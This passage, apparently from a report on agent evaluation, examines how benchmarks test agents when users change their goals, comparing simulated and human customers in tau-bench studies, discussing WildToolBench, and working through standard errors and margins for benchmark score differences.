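A grader that checks only the final booking also misses stale values that the agent later corrects. If the agent first searched for the outdated number of guests, two, in ten of the 66 successful conversations where the user changed the request, all ten would still pass. To count stale arguments, a tester has to read every call made after the change, including those in successful conversations.

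The same kind of grader can make an erratic agent look consistent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes software tasks where a fixed set of tests gives very different runs the same score. Steady scores over repeated runs show that the grading is stable, but the agent may have worked differently each time.

### People in place of simulated customers

Two studies from 2026 compared τ-bench's simulated customers with people.

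In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups covered the full set, and everyone talked to the same agent, running on GPT-5.2. GPT-5 screened the conversations, and the researchers kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions well enough. They then had 31 language models play the same customers.

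The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, though the usual inflation was smaller than that maximum implies. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions.

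The simulators also wrote differently. The table shows the percentage of the customer's messages with each feature.

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite wording | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Wording that suggests a new approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one retail task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The person identified himself with only a name and ZIP code, gave more details when the agent asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task where the agent had found the wrong reservation, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for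 a different trip.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring changed goals, but it counts messages with phrases such as "instead" and "on second thought". A customer who asks to exchange a blue suitcase for a red one "instead" would count as changing her goal, even if she had wanted the red one all along. Some simulators also use these phrases more often than people do, and others less often. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used them in 8% of its messages, compared with 12% for people.

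Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and staying cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. This is plausible, but they didn't vary these habits one at a time. When they instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal details gradually, hedge and push back, it became less polite, as intended, but the agent's success rates moved further from those with people. The average gap across five levels of task difficulty rose from 0.18 to 0.29. With its ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of only 0.086, close to the 0.081 between different groups of people. So a simulator can produce roughly the right scores without sounding much like a person.

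Participants' ratings of success also differed from those of τ-bench's grader. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that it passed. Some of the latter were probably correct refusals, since the grader passed 81% of the conversations in which the customer said a policy had stood in the way. Customers can also be wrong. A customer who is told that her booking is done may be satisfied even if it has the old date.

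### Who the user is

Seshadri and colleagues also ran a study with people, recruiting about 40 participants for each of nine groups. Six groups were in the United States, divided by age and by whether participants spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. The other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each candidate five times with a simulated customer and took three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100%, so the average with simulated customers was 50%.

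The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. The differences from its results with the simulated customer were larger at particular difficulty levels. It succeeded with 30.8% of these participants on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks it had solved 60% of the time in simulation. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy.

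Part of that pattern could arise even if people and simulators behaved identically. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases, making the task appear impossible. Its success rate on that task would then rise in any new set of conversations. A fresh batch of simulated runs would show how much of the gap is real. Similarly, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level when they told the simulated customer to be less polite, but with only five runs per task, many would have moved anyway.

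The differences between groups of people are more informative. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent called tools with wrong arguments in 25.2% of conversations with the first group, 39.0% with the second and 32.2% with the simulated customer. A test with one simulated user can't show how much its rate of stale arguments would vary between such groups.

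Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They judged that the customer caused the failure in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. People left things out, misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it.

### Consequences for tests of changed goals

Neither study was designed to examine changed goals. The participants had fixed instructions, and Seshadri and colleagues told theirs not to add anything to them. The nearest equivalent is a planned fallback, in which the participant knows every step before the conversation begins. In one task, a customer short of credit asks to split the payment, then to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to cheaper versions, and finally to cancel the order.

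The results still give reasons to doubt some of the scores. Tack and colleagues' simulated users announce every correction, but a real user might just type "3 now". A real user might also forget to mention half of a change, and the grader would count the resulting error against the agent.

Simulated users may also reveal information too soon. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which grades the simulated user separately from the agent, gives the example of a customer who supplies a phone number before the agent asks, so the agent never has to gather it. It also reports that simulated users' most common failure barely affects the agent's score. In a test of unannounced changes, a user who volunteers her new €200 budget makes the change explicit. A user who restates the whole final goal, as in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' live IntentFlux experiment, removes the need to track it.

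The difference in scores between conversations with and without a goal change is more reliable than the scores themselves. If the same overly helpful simulator plays the user in both, it should raise both scores, and the difference may still be about right. This no longer holds if the simulator is especially helpful about goal changes.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. To test changed goals, people would need to do each task both with and without the change. They would still be acting, since someone told to move a trip has no real trip at stake.

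### "How about Shanghai?"

Another approach is to start from what users write. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a large collection of user logs and used samples from it to guide the writing of WildToolBench, released in April 2026. The benchmark has 256 dialogues with four tasks each. Language models drafted the dialogues, and experts selected, corrected and rewrote them. In one draft, the user asks about the weather in Beijing and then asks, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The experts shortened the second question to "How about Shanghai?"

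That short question requires much the same work as a revision. The agent has to replace the city and keep the day and the kind of request, even though the user hasn't said anything in her first question was wrong. None of the corrections in Tack and colleagues' tests is this brief.

Yu and colleagues write that in a series of tasks, 80% of users ask follow-up questions and may change or leave out earlier details. They cite work from 2019 and 2023 for this figure and say that it agrees with their own observations, so it isn't a rate measured in their logs. It also doesn't mean that 80% of users change their goals. The three patterns they build into the dialogues all concern missing information: a detail that the user gave earlier, a pronoun or ellipsis that refers back, and a detail from more than two turns before. The last was the hardest, and no model scored above 50% on it.

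They also report that accuracy falls as the type of task changes more often within a dialogue, by as much as 30%. The types are requests that need one tool, several tools, a clarifying question or just a reply, so switching between two unrelated requests that each need one tool would not count as a change.

None of the 57 models completed all four tasks in more than 15% of dialogues, but a model can score this low while solving most individual tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, solved 61.0% of them. If its successes were independent, it would complete all four tasks in $0.61^4$, or about 14%, of dialogues, and the actual figure was 14.5%. Its accuracy fell from 78.1% on the first task to 50.4% on the fourth. Position alone may not explain the fall, because only the later tasks require the agent to find missing details in the conversation.

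Wrong argument values made up only 7% to 15% of the errors for the 16 models in the main error analysis. Unnecessary calls, wrong tools and refusals were often more common. Some of the wrong values may have been left over from earlier tasks, but Yu and colleagues don't count these separately.

The production sessions behind Drift-Bench++ are closer to real use, but they contain only the goal changes that users eventually revealed. Neither source shows how often users change their goals, so testers can't yet weight each kind of change by its frequency.

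### How far a score can move by chance

Any score would be a little different on another set of tasks of the same kind. For an observed success rate $\hat\theta$ on $N$ independent tasks, the usual standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}}$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. The table applies this to a score of 70%. The last column gives the margin for the difference between two such scores from separate sets of tasks. All figures are in percentage points.

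| Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | ±12.7 | ±18.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | ±9.0 | ±12.7 |
| 200 | 3.2 | ±6.4 | ±9.0 |

Reducing the last margin to three points would take about 1,800 tasks in each set.

On small tests even these margins are slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model solves none or all of the tasks, because the standard error is then zero. GPT-5.1, for example, solved none of Tack and colleagues' 50 software tasks after two switches. For that result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 7%.

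Giving an agent the same tasks in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because a task that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other. If $b$ tasks newly fail and $c$ newly succeed, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

In the invented booking test, $b = 20$, $c = 6$ and $N = 100$, so the drop of 14 points has a standard error of 4.9 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 6.2 points. The benefit of pairing can be much larger, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which paired analysis was several times more powerful.

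The same formula applies to the stale values. Among the 80 tasks in that example, 12 changed conversations and four repeated controls had the old number of guests. If no task appears in both groups, the difference of eight tasks has a 95% interval from about 0 to 16, so 100 pairs of conversations are barely enough to show that the change caused any stale values.

Repeated runs deal with a different source of error, the agent's own inconsistency. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. It varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

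Running each task several times helps most when both conditions use the same tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds about 70% of the time on 100 tasks, with half the variance coming from differences between tasks and half from inconsistency on the same task. Four runs per task lower the standard error of a single score only from 4.6 points to 3.6, because there are still only 100 tasks. But if a change lowers the chance of success equally on every task, the differences between tasks cancel out in a paired comparison. The standard error of the difference is then 4.6 points with one run per condition and 2.3 with four, compared with 6.5 for one run per condition on unrelated tasks.

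However, four runs of 100 tasks do not give 400 independent results. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 2.3 points for the single score instead of 3.6. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated attempts at the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the differences on individual questions along with their standard errors, which few of the tests of changed goals do.

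Several differences of a few points are therefore too small to support a conclusion:

- On BIRD-SQL, GPT-5.5's score rose by three points when Tack and colleagues added revisions to the switches, and by another three when they added reveals. Each step is a net difference of three questions out of 100.
- In InterruptBench, Claude Opus 4.5 did best with additions and worst with retractions, but only six tasks out of 165 separate the two.
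- Tao and colleagues' running summary raised GPT-5.5's success on τ-bench's airline tasks by three points. With four attempts at each of 50 tasks, that is six more successes in 200 attempts.
- In Intent-Eval, an accepted change lowered the average by 1.12 points more than clarification did. Even if all 3,312 answers in each condition were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 1.2 points.

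The extra loss after a rejected change in Intent-Eval, 3.63 points, is harder to judge. It is about three times that standard error, but eight models answered the same 414 tasks, so their results aren't independent. Pairing might make the estimate more precise, and only the results for individual tasks could resolve this.

The scores can establish larger differences. Two task switches lowered GPT-5.5's score on 200 math problems by 11.5 points, and even without pairing results by problem, the margin of error on that drop is only about ±4.8 points.
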